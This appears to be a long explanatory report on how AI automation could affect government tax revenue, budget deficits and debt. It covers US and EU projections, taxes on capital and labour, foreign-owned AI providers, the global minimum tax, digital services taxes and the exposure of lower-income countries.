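In their most disruptive scenario, GDP ends up 35 per cent larger and capital owners receive the entire gain. If existing income is taxed at the current average of 20.6 per cent and the extra income at 15 per cent, revenue rises by about a quarter. The government collects more money but a smaller share of GDP, as in the example with output of 112.

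### How far would the labour share have to fall?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, considers the danger to revenue overstated. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, published in May 2026, calculates how far the labour share would have to fall before American tax revenue fell too. If the share stayed at 57 per cent, a year's growth would raise revenue from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion. To cancel that increase, the share would have to drop to about 52 per cent in a single year. Revenue would then rise again unless the share kept falling, to 47 per cent in the second year and about 21 per cent by the tenth. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 per cent a year.

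ITIF's calculation has two flaws that work in opposite directions. Revenue growth of more than 4 per cent a year must include inflation, so revenue that stayed level in dollars would still buy less. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year after inflation, the labour share has to fall by only about 2 points in the first year, or 18 points over ten years, for revenue to buy less.

The other flaw is that ITIF subtracts a 17 per cent tax on the lost labour income but adds no tax on the capital income that replaces it, which makes revenue look too vulnerable. If the government collected 10 per cent of that capital income, each dollar that moved from labour to capital would cost it 7 cents instead of 17. With both corrections, the labour share would have to fall by almost 5 percentage points in the first year before revenue fell, which is close to ITIF's original figure. Over ten years it would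 have to fall by about 44 points, to 13 per cent, which strengthens ITIF's conclusion.

ITIF is therefore right that a fall in revenue in dollar terms would require an extraordinary change. But in its calculation, revenue drops from 17 per cent of GDP to about 11 per cent by the tenth year, when the labour share is 21 per cent, because revenue is still $4.7 trillion while GDP has grown by about half. ITIF does not consider whether that would cover what the government needs to spend.

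If AI spreads as earlier technologies did, the historical record is good evidence against a sudden collapse in tax revenue. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after industrial machinery and computers arrived. But we can learn little about transformative AI from that record or from the post-war growth in revenue.

The calculation also covers only the United States. Ieong and colleagues simulate an average OECD country under six scenarios, in which cumulative revenue over ten years ranges from roughly unchanged to 15 per cent lower. Their results are worse partly because they account for profits that go to AI companies abroad, where the country cannot tax them.

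### Whose wages disappear

The government's loss depends a great deal on which workers AI replaces, but ITIF applies a single tax rate to all labour income. If profits taxed at 15 per cent replace the $300,000 salary of a lawyer who pays 35 per cent in tax, the government loses $60,000 a year. If profits taxed at the same rate replace the wages of a cleaner who pays roughly 15 per cent, mostly in payroll taxes, it loses almost nothing. Dynan and colleagues similarly say that low-paid workers' average income tax rate may be close to the rate on capital or even below it.

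In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the research organisation RAND, Wenger (2026) expects the first case to be common. The brief cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 per cent of American working hours over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be hit hardest, and high earners like these pay much of the tax on labour.

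AI could also make some highly paid people more productive and raise their salaries. Iselin and Nunn find that greater inequality among workers would increase revenue, and less would reduce it, because tax rates rise with income. AI could therefore raise or lower tax revenue depending on whether it assists top earners or replaces them.

Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a longer RAND report, also consider who keeps the savings. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for bookkeeping that AI can do for $10,000. If one firm controls the technology, it might charge $90,000 and make $80,000 in taxable profit. If many firms offer the same AI, competition might push the price close to $10,000. Most of the savings would then go to customers, and there would be little profit to tax.

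Price and Suresh conclude that corporate taxes would not make up for the lost taxes on wages, whether a few firms own the AI or it is cheap and widely available. In the first case, corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. In the second, falling prices could reduce receipts in dollars even if the economy produced as much as before. Even if displaced workers eventually found jobs with similar pay, the shock to revenue would resemble that of a recession.

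The second case may be less damaging than it sounds. When prices fall, each dollar of revenue buys more, but debts fixed in dollars become harder to repay. Customers who save on bookkeeping will spend some of the money elsewhere, creating taxable income for other firms and workers. Central banks also try to prevent a general fall in prices, though they might struggle if AI cut costs very quickly.

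### Receipts during the AI boom

American federal revenue is still growing. It came to $4.8 trillion in the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). That was 3 per cent more than a year earlier, before adjusting for inflation.

CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that individual income taxes and payroll taxes each grew by 5 per cent in the first seven months of the fiscal year, while corporate income tax fell by 23 per cent. Total revenue rose by 7 per cent, but more than half of the increase came from customs duties. Without them, revenue would have risen by only 2.6 per cent.

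By September, corporate tax payments had fallen 25 per cent, or $96 billion, although companies were reporting some of their best profits in years. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) attributes much of the fall to spending on AI. A law passed in 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of many investments at once instead of over several years. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for December 2025* (2026) also links the decline to these larger deductions. Microsoft told investors in July that its current tax bill was $2.5 billion, down from $14.1 billion a year earlier.

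Suppose a company earns $100 million a year before deducting the cost of equipment, and in the first year it spends $60 million on computers that last five years. If it spreads the deduction evenly over the five years, it pays about $18.5 million in tax each year. If it deducts everything at once, it pays $8.4 million in the first year and $21 million in each of the next four. The total is $92.4 million either way, so deducting everything at once delays some of the government's revenue but doesn't reduce it.

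The delay can last a long time if the company buys more equipment every year. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood describe the extreme case, in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, leaving little taxable profit. Today's boom is far from that, and corporate tax receipts should recover at least partly if investment slows.

Corporate tax payments also fell because the Treasury loosened a minimum tax on large companies and many firms finished paying a one-off charge, introduced in 2017, on foreign profits. Companies do not explain their quarterly tax payments, so forecasters cannot yet tell how much of the fall comes from AI. Corporate taxes were already low before this year's spending. *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less*, by the liberal research group ITEP, found that 706 profitable corporations paid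 10.4 per cent of their American profits in federal income tax in 2025, about half the legal rate.

The AI boom has raised revenue forecasts in some states. *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom* (Marsden, 2026) reports that California has raised its forecast of general tax revenue by $53 billion over three budget years. Investors are selling shares that AI has made more valuable, and technology companies are paying some employees very well. Minnesota also expects more revenue from capital gains and corporate profits, and credits AI investment for much of its stronger economic outlook.

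These windfalls show that governments can collect substantial revenue from AI's gains even when companies' deductions offset much of their profit. But the windfalls depend on share prices, which reflect what investors expect AI to earn. If those expectations fall, California could quickly lose much of the extra revenue, even if AI continues to raise output.

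## Would government budgets improve once spending is counted?

AI growth would improve public budgets only if it raised revenue by more than it raised spending. Spending could rise if richer voters expect better schools and hospitals.

### A European budget, term by term

Bastani and colleagues fill in their budget identity, in which the deficit is spending minus revenue, with 2023 data for the EU's 27 members. Out of every 100 euros of value added, the amounts are:

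| Item | Calculation | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of public services | | 18.3 |
| Tax on labour | 37.0% of 51.9 | 19.2 |
| Tax on capital | 19.6% of 48.1 | 9.4 |
| Tax on consumption | 19.6% of 81.7 | 16.0 |
| Left for everything else | | 26.3 |

Public services here are public administration, defence, education, health and social work. "Everything else" is mostly cash benefits such as pensions, which cost 17.6 euros. The labour share looks low because the study counts all the income of the self-employed as capital income.

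If everything else stays constant as a share of the economy, the deficit can change in only two ways:

change in deficit = 1.196 × change in services' share of the economy − 0.174 × change in the labour share

The 0.174 is the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. The 1.196 is larger than one because public services bear no consumption tax. When a euro of output moves from private consumption to public services, the state spends that euro and also loses 19.6 cents of consumption tax.

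### Why services become more expensive

In 1967 the economist William Baumol explained why the cost of services such as teaching and nursing tends to keep rising. Suppose new software lets accountants handle many more clients, and office pay rises by 10 per cent. A care home must then raise pay too or lose staff, even though each carer still looks after the same number of residents. If it matches the rise and wages make up four fifths of its costs, caring for each resident costs 8 per cent more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Society can still afford more care than before, because the rest of the economy has become more productive, but a government that pays for care out of taxes faces a bigger bill.

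Bastani and colleagues build this into a model with a private sector and a public-service sector that compete for the same workers. Machines initially do about 54 per cent of the tasks in the private sector and 22 per cent in public services. In the main scenario, AI raises the private share by 5 percentage points and the public share by 2.5. Using a machine for a newly automated task saves 20 per cent of the task's cost at first. Investors supply as much capital as firms want at the going world rate, everyone stays employed and tax rates don't change.

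This is a large shock. The labour share of companies worldwide fell by about 5 points between 1975 and 2012, and in this scenario the private sector's labour share falls by about another 5.

The effect on the deficit depends on how many services the government provides afterwards. Bastani and colleagues compare two extremes. In one, the government keeps the quantity of services fixed, such as the number of school places and hospital treatments. In the other, it provides the amount people would choose if they had to pay what the services cost.

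| | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Growth in public services | 11.3% | 0% |
| Effect of service spending on the deficit | +0.09 points | −2.45 points |
| Effect of the shift from labour to capital | +0.79 points | +0.91 points |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |

Baumol's cost disease adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit, as wages rise by 2.8 per cent and the cost of a given amount of public services rises by 1.5 per cent. The deficit widens mainly because public services grow as fast as the economy while tax revenue grows more slowly.

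When services stay fixed, the budget improves because the country spends a much smaller share of its income on them. Private consumption rises by 17 per cent while schools and hospitals provide no more than before. Few electorates would accept that for long, so the first column is probably the better guide to what would happen. A government could also choose a level of services between the two. In the main scenario, services could grow by 7.3 per cent without changing the deficit.

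In the model, automating public services faster makes the deficit slightly worse if services follow demand. The deficit widens by 0.83 points with no automation of public services, and by 0.92 points with as much automation as in the private sector. Automation makes each service cheaper, but it also makes the country richer, so people want more services. The private sector sets wages, so all the extra income goes to capital, which governments tax lightly.

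AI that helps public employees do more, without replacing them, improves government budgets. If a teacher can prepare lessons in half the time, public services cost less to provide and no income moves from labour to capital.

### How far the European result holds

The deficit shrinks in all 27 countries when public services stay fixed, but widens in all of them when services follow demand. The increase ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia. It varies mostly because of differences in taxation, and much less because of the size of the public sector. Slovakia's tax rate on labour is 29 points higher than its rate on capital, while the gap is about 7 points in Luxembourg and the Netherlands.

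Rankings of individual countries are less reliable. Greece has the second-largest increase but drops to 23rd if two thirds of self-employed people's income counts as labour income.

If the stock of capital is fixed, wages fall by 9 to 10 per cent, but the deficit still widens when services follow demand, by 0.47 points, and still shrinks when they stay fixed, by 0.34 points.

Some of the other simplifications make the outcome look better than it might be. Nobody in the model loses their job, so the government never has to pay more unemployment benefit. Demand for public services rises only in proportion to income, whereas Americans have spent a growing share of their income on health as they have become richer. Residents also own all the capital in the model, but foreign ownership would reduce what the state can collect.

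Another simplification has the opposite effect. Firms in the model earn no economic rents, such as monopoly profits. If firms do earn them, a government that taxes them more heavily than ordinary returns would lose less revenue than in the model.

An increase of 0.87 points is significant but manageable. It is about two thirds of the rise in age-related public spending that the European Commission projects for the EU between 2022 and 2070. On the model's figures, a government could cover it by raising the effective tax rate on capital from 19.6 to about 21.3 per cent, as long as investors didn't respond by investing less.

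### Why American projections look better

The United States federal government would gain from AI growth in all four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues examine. They start from CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent in 2056. They add faster growth in total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

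| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Workers who lose their jobs | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's projection | None | – | – | 175% of GDP |
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | None | 136% |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | None | 126% |
| 3. Jobs lost, new ones emerge | 0.5 points | The richest fifth | 2% | About 126% |
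| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 6% | 126% |

Debt falls by 39 points in the first scenario, and 30 of those points come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Revenue contributes 2 points because it rises slightly as a share of GDP. The other 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after subtracting the cost of higher interest rates.

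Spending lags behind partly because of the law and partly because of CBO's methods. Once people retire, their pensions rise with prices, so faster wage growth doesn't increase them. CBO assumes that faster growth doesn't affect spending on Medicare, the health programme for older people, during the first ten years. As incomes rise, fewer people are poor enough to qualify for Medicaid. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year for things such as defence, transport and research, falls from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056, although some of that fall would happen without AI.

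Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let all this happen. Discretionary spending outside defence has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, nor has spending on benefit programmes other than Social Security and health. Defence spending has also shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades. If Congress kept all its spending in line with GDP, faster growth would reduce debt by only about 9 percentage points in the first scenario, to 166 per cent of GDP. The reduction would most likely be between 9 and 39 points, because Congress sets discretionary budgets every year but would have to change the law to alter the pension rule.

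The American and European studies therefore disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both find that growth improves the budget if public spending grows more slowly than the economy, and that most or all of the improvement disappears if spending keeps up.

In the second scenario, four fifths of the population gain nothing from the growth, but debt falls by 10 points more than in the first because rich people pay higher tax rates.

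The fourth scenario has twice the productivity boost of the second but improves the budget no more, because it shifts the extra income to capital. The government collects 25.9 per cent of the extra income in the second scenario and only 15 per cent in the fourth, so revenue after 30 years would be about 21.3 per cent of GDP in the second and 19.1 per cent in the fourth. Spending lags further behind GDP in the larger economy, but the lower revenue share cancels the benefit. If the extra income in the fourth scenario went to both workers and capital owners in the richest fifth, debt would fall by 94 percentage points, to 81 per cent of GDP.

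The third and fourth scenarios probably overstate the relief to government budgets. Dynan and colleagues assume that longer hours, better skills or more machinery make up for the work that displaced people no longer do, and they don't estimate the cost of supporting those people.

### What happens when people lose their jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale included that cost in estimates it published in May 2026. It assumed that productivity would grow by 2.5 per cent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 per cent over the past decade. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the results for 2035:

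| Scenario | Federal debt in 2035 |
|---|---|
| No AI surge | 118% of GDP |
| AI surge, full employment | 100.3% |
| AI surge, fewer people in work, $5,500 a year for each displaced worker | About 108% |
| AI surge, fewer people in work, about $42,000 a year for each | 112% |

With full employment, the annual deficit would be 3.7 per cent of GDP in 2035 instead of 6.2 per cent, and debt would stay near today's level. The lower payment is roughly what the government now spends per unemployed worker, and the higher payment is roughly what it spends per retiree.

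Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, concludes that AI could reverse the rise in debt only if the government gave up supporting displaced workers. But the figures suggest that the loss of work adds more to the debt than the support does, so keeping people employed would help the budget more than cutting their benefits. Raising the payment by about $36,500 per person adds 4 points to the debt. If the cost is proportional, the first $5,500 adds only about 0.6 points. The other 7 points or so of the difference between full employment and the $5,500 case would then come from fewer people working, and the government couldn't avoid them by refusing to help.

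The productivity assumption is reasonable. According to the Chicago Fed, productivity in private business outside farming grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year from 2023 to 2026, up from 1.1 per cent between 2011 and 2019. A few years of faster growth have not repaired the federal budget, which still has a deficit of about 6 per cent of GDP, but the benefits would build up if that growth continued.

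In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce the annual US deficit from roughly 6 to 2 per cent of GDP by 2036. But they estimate that side effects of AI could cancel more than half of that gain. Income would move to capital, fewer people would work, retirees would live longer, interest rates would rise, and an arms race could raise defence spending.

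Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that better medicine could add 3 million people of retirement age by 2036, and that 6 million fewer people might be working. Higher interest rates would cost about $60 billion, and extra defence spending about $350 billion over the decade. These two costs are small compared with the side effects' possible total of more than $1 trillion a year, so most of the loss must come from the shift to capital, lower employment and longer lives. Longer lives differ from the other side effects because they greatly benefit the people who live them, even though they cost the treasury money.

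Other rich countries have a similar problem. In OECD modelling reported in Modern Diplomacy's *AI Boom Won't Magically Fix the Debt Problem Facing Major Economies* (2026), public debt is about 10 percentage points of GDP lower by the mid-2030s than it would otherwise be if AI raises both productivity and employment. Debt would still rise from around 110 per cent of GDP now to roughly 150 per cent.

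### Faster growth can raise the cost of debt

When companies expect higher profits, they borrow more to invest. Households that expect to be richer have less reason to save. More borrowing and less saving push up interest rates, including the rates governments pay.

A country's debt relative to its GDP follows a simple rule:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + deficit before interest

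Suppose debt equals 100 per cent of GDP, the interest rate and growth are both 4 per cent, and the budget balances before interest payments. The debt ratio stays the same. If growth rises to 4.5 per cent, the ratio falls by about half a point a year. But the government has to replace old bonds as they mature, and if the new ones pay 4.5 per cent, the ratio eventually stops falling.

CBO expects interest rates to rise by about as much as productivity growth does, so the effect on existing debt contributes little in the projections by Dynan and colleagues. If interest rates didn't rise at all, debt in their first scenario would be lower by another 12 percentage points of GDP after 30 years.

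Interest rates may rise less if AI replaces workers. Melina and Villa (2025), in *From Servers to Rates*, an International Monetary Fund paper, find that investment in AI raises the natural interest rate (the rate that keeps the economy in balance) when AI complements labour, but requires looser monetary policy when AI replaces it. The investment firm PIMCO suggests that people who fear for their jobs may save more and buy safe assets such as government bonds, which would push rates down. Rich people also save much of their income, so a shift of income towards capital could have a similar effect. Governments might therefore pay less interest in the scenarios that hurt their revenue most. The fourth scenario in Dynan and colleagues' work, which doubles the rise in interest rates along with growth, may be too pessimistic about rates.

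For now, interest rates seem to be under upward pressure. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, sees heavy spending on data centres and chips despite high rates as a sign that the natural rate may have risen since the pandemic, according to investingLive's *AI could trigger most significant reorganization of work in generations*. She adds that the natural rate could fall again once the productivity gains arrive, or if AI widens inequality.

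Countries that gain little from AI could still face higher interest rates, because investors move money to wherever returns are highest. The newsletter Silicon Continent estimates that interest rates would rise by 1.18 percentage points if AI raised productivity growth by as much as that growth has fallen since 1950. A European government with debt equal to its GDP would eventually pay about 1.2 per cent of GDP more in interest each year, even if AI did not raise growth in Europe. That is more than the increase in the deficit in the main scenario by Bastani and colleagues, which leaves out interest.

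### Which choices bring relief

Pensions and other cash benefits give governments more room than the European results suggest. Bastani and colleagues assume in their main scenario that benefits grow as fast as the economy, but many countries link them to prices or wages. The combinations below all start from the same advance in AI:

| Public services | Pensions and other cash benefits | Change in the EU deficit |
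|---|---|---|
| Follow demand | Grow with the economy | +0.9 points |
| Follow demand | Grow with wages | About −0.6 points |
| Follow demand | Rise only with prices | About −1.1 points |
| Stay fixed | Grow with the economy | −1.5 points |

Linking benefits to wages looks like the easiest of these savings to defend. Pensioners would keep up with workers, though both would fall behind the owners of capital. Linking benefits only to prices would leave pensioners behind workers as well. The gap between pensioners and workers would be small in the European scenario, where wages rise by only 2.8 per cent, but large in the first American scenario, where wages grow with the economy for 30 years. The savings would shrink if displaced workers started claiming benefits.

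Rogoff doubts that politicians would use the growth to repair their budgets. In *Will AI solve wealthy countries’ debt woes?* (Arab News), he argues that voters have hardly begun to adjust to higher interest rates, ageing populations and rising defence costs, and that older electorates will tilt spending further against the young. He expects AI to worsen deficits before it reduces them, because job losses could come quickly and governments would have priorities other than saving money during that disruption.

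He offers no estimates, but the American record gives him some support. Median personal income has grown by more than 50 per cent after inflation in half a century, yet voters are still reluctant to accept higher taxes or lower benefits. Bove notes that the internet boom helped cut the federal deficit by roughly 60 per cent between 1992 and 2002, but the gains disappeared within a decade. But much of the federal budget has grown only in line with GDP over the long run, which is less alarming than Rogoff's prediction that a windfall might lead to even larger deficits. Even spending that only kept pace with GDP would use up most of the relief in the American projections.

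A government can keep services growing in line with the economy and still protect its budget if it collects more of the income that moves to capital. In the fourth American scenario, taxing the extra income at 25.9 per cent instead of 15 per cent lowers debt after 30 years by 45 percentage points of GDP, more than the entire benefit of faster growth in the first scenario.

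## What happens to countries whose AI is owned abroad?

When income shifts from wages to capital, governments find it harder to tax that income if the capital's owners live abroad. Companies from a few countries, above all the United States and China, supply much of the world's AI, so many other countries could lose taxable wages without gaining taxable profits.

### Following one payment

Suppose a European firm spends 50,000 euros a year, including social contributions, to employ a translator. The firm replaces her with an AI service that costs 20,000 euros a year and takes the other 30,000 as profit. Suppose also that the firm's owners live in the country and that residents spend all their after-tax income. The table uses average EU tax rates from Bastani and colleagues: 37.0 per cent on labour income, 19.6 per cent on capital income, and a consumption tax that adds 19.6 per cent to prices.

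| Tax collected in the firm's country (euros) | Local employee | AI from a local provider | AI from a foreign provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax and social contributions | 18,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax on the firm's extra profit | 0 | 5,880 | 5,880 |
| Tax on the AI provider's income | 0 | 3,920 | 0 |
| Consumption tax when residents spend the money | 5,160 | 6,590 | 3,950 |
| Total | 23,660 | 16,390 | 9,830 |

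When the AI is owned abroad, the state loses 13,830 euros a year. Just over half of this loss arises because capital is taxed less than labour, and the rest because the provider's income leaves the country.

VAT on the AI service itself adds no tax revenue here. Under EU rules, a business that buys a service from abroad charges itself the VAT and then deducts the same amount. Banks, insurers and hospitals usually can't deduct it, so they would pay about 4,000 euros in VAT. Households also pay VAT on AI subscriptions, even when the seller is abroad. VAT therefore taxes foreign AI much more effectively when consumers buy it than when employers do.

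The table also leaves out what the translator does next. If she finds another job that costs her new employer about 29,000 euros, revenue returns to its old level, and a better-paid job would raise it above that level.

### Which country may tax the profit

A country can tax income because it arises there (taxation by source) or because the person or company receiving it is resident there (taxation by residence). Most countries do some of both. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed presence there, such as an office or a factory. An AI company can serve the translator's old employer from a data centre abroad, so her government usually cannot tax the AI company's profit.

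Even if a foreign AI provider has a local office, the country may collect little tax on its profits. Suppose a provider's French subsidiary sells AI services for 20 million euros and spends 1 million on staff. If it pays the group's Irish company 18.9 million for the right to sell the model, only 100,000 euros of profit remain in France. The law requires this payment, called a transfer price, to match what unrelated companies would agree to, but companies rarely sell the rights to a leading AI model to outsiders, so tax officials have little to compare it with. A group can also move the legal ownership of software to a low-tax country more easily than it can move a factory.

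### When foreigners own the new capital

Bastani and colleagues find that AI improves the budget in their main European scenario if public services stay fixed. The improvement disappears when they assume foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds and residents earn nothing from assets abroad.

| Owners of the new capital | Who taxes their income from it | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services stay fixed |
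|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | The EU | +0.87 points | −1.54 points |
| Foreigners | The owners' country | +2.9 points | +2.9 points |
| Foreigners | The EU, where firms use the capital | +0.8 points | +0.2 points |

If services stay fixed, about 11 of every 100 euros of value added go to foreign owners. When only the owners' country taxes that income, the EU loses the capital tax on it and the consumption tax that residents would have paid when they spent it. Each loss is about 2.2 euros, and together they turn an improvement of 1.5 points into a deterioration of 2.9.

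Letting services follow demand makes no difference to the 2.9 points, because residents' incomes grow too little for them to want many more services. Wages rise by 2.8 per cent and income from the capital that residents already own stays the same, so their total income before tax grows by only about 1.5 per cent, while output grows by around 14 per cent.

The 2.9-point increase is probably an overestimate because Europeans own shares in foreign technology companies, partly through their pension funds. In the calculation, pensions and other cash benefits also grow as fast as output, although residents' incomes barely rise. If benefits followed wages instead, the model's figures imply an increase of about 1.1 points. That would still be a deterioration, even though the government would provide no more services than before.

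Taxing the capital where firms use it removes most of the damage. This is easier for data centres and robots inside the country than for AI that a firm buys from abroad over the internet. The tax might also lead investors to build less, which Bastani and colleagues do not model.

### The global minimum tax

Governments designed the global minimum tax to make profit shifting less worthwhile. It applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros and sets a floor of 15 per cent in each country where they book profits. Suppose a group books 100 million euros in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Ignoring an allowance for staff and equipment, the missing tax is 10 million. Three rules decide who can collect it:

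1. The low-tax country has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't collect the money, the parent company's country can do so under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share it under the undertaxed profits rule.

For financial years starting in 2026 or later, groups with an American parent can opt out of the second and third rules. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces this "side-by-side" arrangement to a June 2025 agreement in which the G7 countries accepted that US law already taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD's tax forum adopted the arrangement in January 2026. Only the United States qualified then, according to the accounting network RSM. The law firm Weil notes that American groups must still pay other countries' domestic top-up taxes.

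An important weakness of the American rules is that they pool a group's foreign profits, whereas the global rules test each country separately. High taxes in one country can therefore make up for low taxes in another, so an American AI company can still gain by moving profit to a country that taxes it lightly and has no domestic top-up tax.

Critics cited by RegFollower, a tax news service, say the arrangement locks in billions in lost revenue. According to Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD's Business Group Says* (2026), the OECD's business advisory body says the arrangement averts retaliatory taxes. Both could be right. Before the G7 agreement, the US Congress was considering a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule.

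A country that only buys AI loses little directly from the American exemption, because the minimum tax would have brought it little revenue anyway. The undertaxed profits rule divides revenue according to where a group has its staff and physical assets, so a country where the group has only customers gets no share. The OECD describes domestic top-up taxes as a primary way to protect local tax bases, particularly in developing countries. But these taxes apply only to profit that a company books in the country, and a provider with no presence there books none.

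An earlier OECD plan would have helped such countries more. It would have let the countries where the largest multinationals' customers live tax a quarter of those companies' profits above 10 per cent of revenue. Governments never brought the plan into force. They have now asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

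### Taxes on digital sales and the threat of tariffs

More than a dozen countries have introduced digital services taxes, which apply to a company's revenue from local users regardless of where the company books its profit.

The EU may add its own digital services tax. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed a 3 per cent tax to help fund the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. According to *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (Stanciuc, 2026), it would cover online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data. It would apply to companies with more than 750 million euros in worldwide revenue and more than 50 million in digital revenue from the EU. Companies would still owe the national taxes that France, Italy and Spain already charge.

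The proposal does not name AI services, so the 20,000 euros that the translator's old employer pays would probably not be taxed. If the tax did cover AI services, it would collect 600 euros from that payment, less than a tenth of what the state loses because the provider is foreign. The European Commission expects the whole tax to raise about 5.9 billion euros a year, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the EU's GDP.

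Governments could charge more than 3 per cent, but a tax on revenue is a crude way to tax profit. At 3 per cent, it takes a tenth of the profit of a company that makes 30 cents of profit on each euro of sales, and more than half the profit of one that makes 5 cents. A company that makes a loss still has to pay. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, argues that European sellers and advertisers bear the cost of the national taxes. The group has an interest in saying so, but providers probably do pass on part of the tax, especially where customers have few alternatives.

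The threat of American tariffs is a bigger obstacle. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies, and said it would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He had already threatened Britain over its tax in April, according to Lacey's *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (2026). The EU sells the United States roughly 500 billion euros of goods a year, and would be putting those sales at risk to gain 5.9 billion.

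Trump's power to carry out the threat is less certain. In February the Supreme Court struck down the country-by-country tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and the general tariff that replaced them could last only 150 days. Other trade laws allow longer-lasting tariffs but usually require an investigation first. Such threats can still work. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

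EU leaders discussed Costa's plan at a summit in late November without agreeing on a budget. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said afterwards that the tax had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). Every member state would have to accept the tax, and negotiators aim to discuss the detailed law in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026).

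Governments could instead tax the use of computing power, but Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes on data centres' electricity or water could push computing offshore.

### Lower-income countries

Countries that sell office work to the rest of the world could lose more than tax revenue. Suppose a European bank pays a call centre in Manila 12,000 euros a year for each agent, and an AI service can do the same work for 4,000. The bank saves 8,000 euros per agent, and at the tax rates used above, its government gains about 2,600 of that. The Philippines loses the full 12,000 in export earnings, including the wages, rent and profits that it could have taxed. The European government's budget improves, unlike when AI replaced a European translator, because the displaced agent paid her taxes in the Philippines.

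If this happened across a whole industry, the exporting country's currency would probably weaken. Imports, including AI services, would cost more, and so would repaying dollar debts. Former call-centre agents would also compete for other jobs, which would push down pay in those jobs. India and the Philippines are especially exposed because both earn a lot from software, customer service and back-office work.

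Most lower-income countries export few such services and have less to lose directly. Their governments collect little tax on wages, since many people farm, trade or work informally. Low pay also protects some jobs for a while, because a firm has no reason to replace a clerk who costs 3,000 euros a year with a service that costs 4,000. Over time, however, these countries could lose a route to growth. Poor countries have often become richer by selling work done for lower wages than elsewhere, and that advantage shrinks as machines become cheaper than even their workers.

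These countries are also badly placed to collect a share of the profits. Few own much of the AI industry, and a small tax office would struggle to challenge a multinational's transfer prices, which takes specialists and years of litigation. A withholding tax is easier to run. If the law requires customers to hold back 10 per cent of what they pay a foreign AI provider, a 20,000 euro contract yields 2,000 euros in tax, and officials don't need to know the provider's profit. But the provider may raise its price to compensate, and existing treaties often forbid the tax.

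Many lower-income countries want the United Nations to write rules that give more weight to taxation by source. In 2021 the UN added an article to its model tax treaty that allows the customer's country to tax payments for automated digital services. The article applies only if two countries include it in their own treaty, and the large providers' home countries have little reason to agree. UN members are also negotiating a tax convention and a protocol on cross-border services, and they plan to finish both in 2027. The United States left those talks in 2025. Without a right to tax AI companies' profits, poor countries would depend on aid or on the companies' voluntary pledges to share those profits.

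### When importing AI is a good deal

Cheap AI from abroad can make a country richer even if it brings in little tax revenue. A reliable diagnostic service may help a rural clinic without a doctor more than it helps a city hospital, and an AI tutor may help a school that can't find a physics teacher more than it helps a well-staffed school. These gains could be largest in poor countries, where expertise is scarcest, provided people have electricity, an internet connection and AI that works well in their language.

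How much a country gains depends heavily on the price. The next table returns to the translator who cost 50,000 euros a year.

| Price of the foreign AI service | Saving for the local firm | Tax collected on the saving | Cost of a new job that would restore the lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 5,000 | 1,640 | 46,500 |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 9,830 | 29,200 |
| 5,000 | 45,000 | 14,750 | 18,800 |

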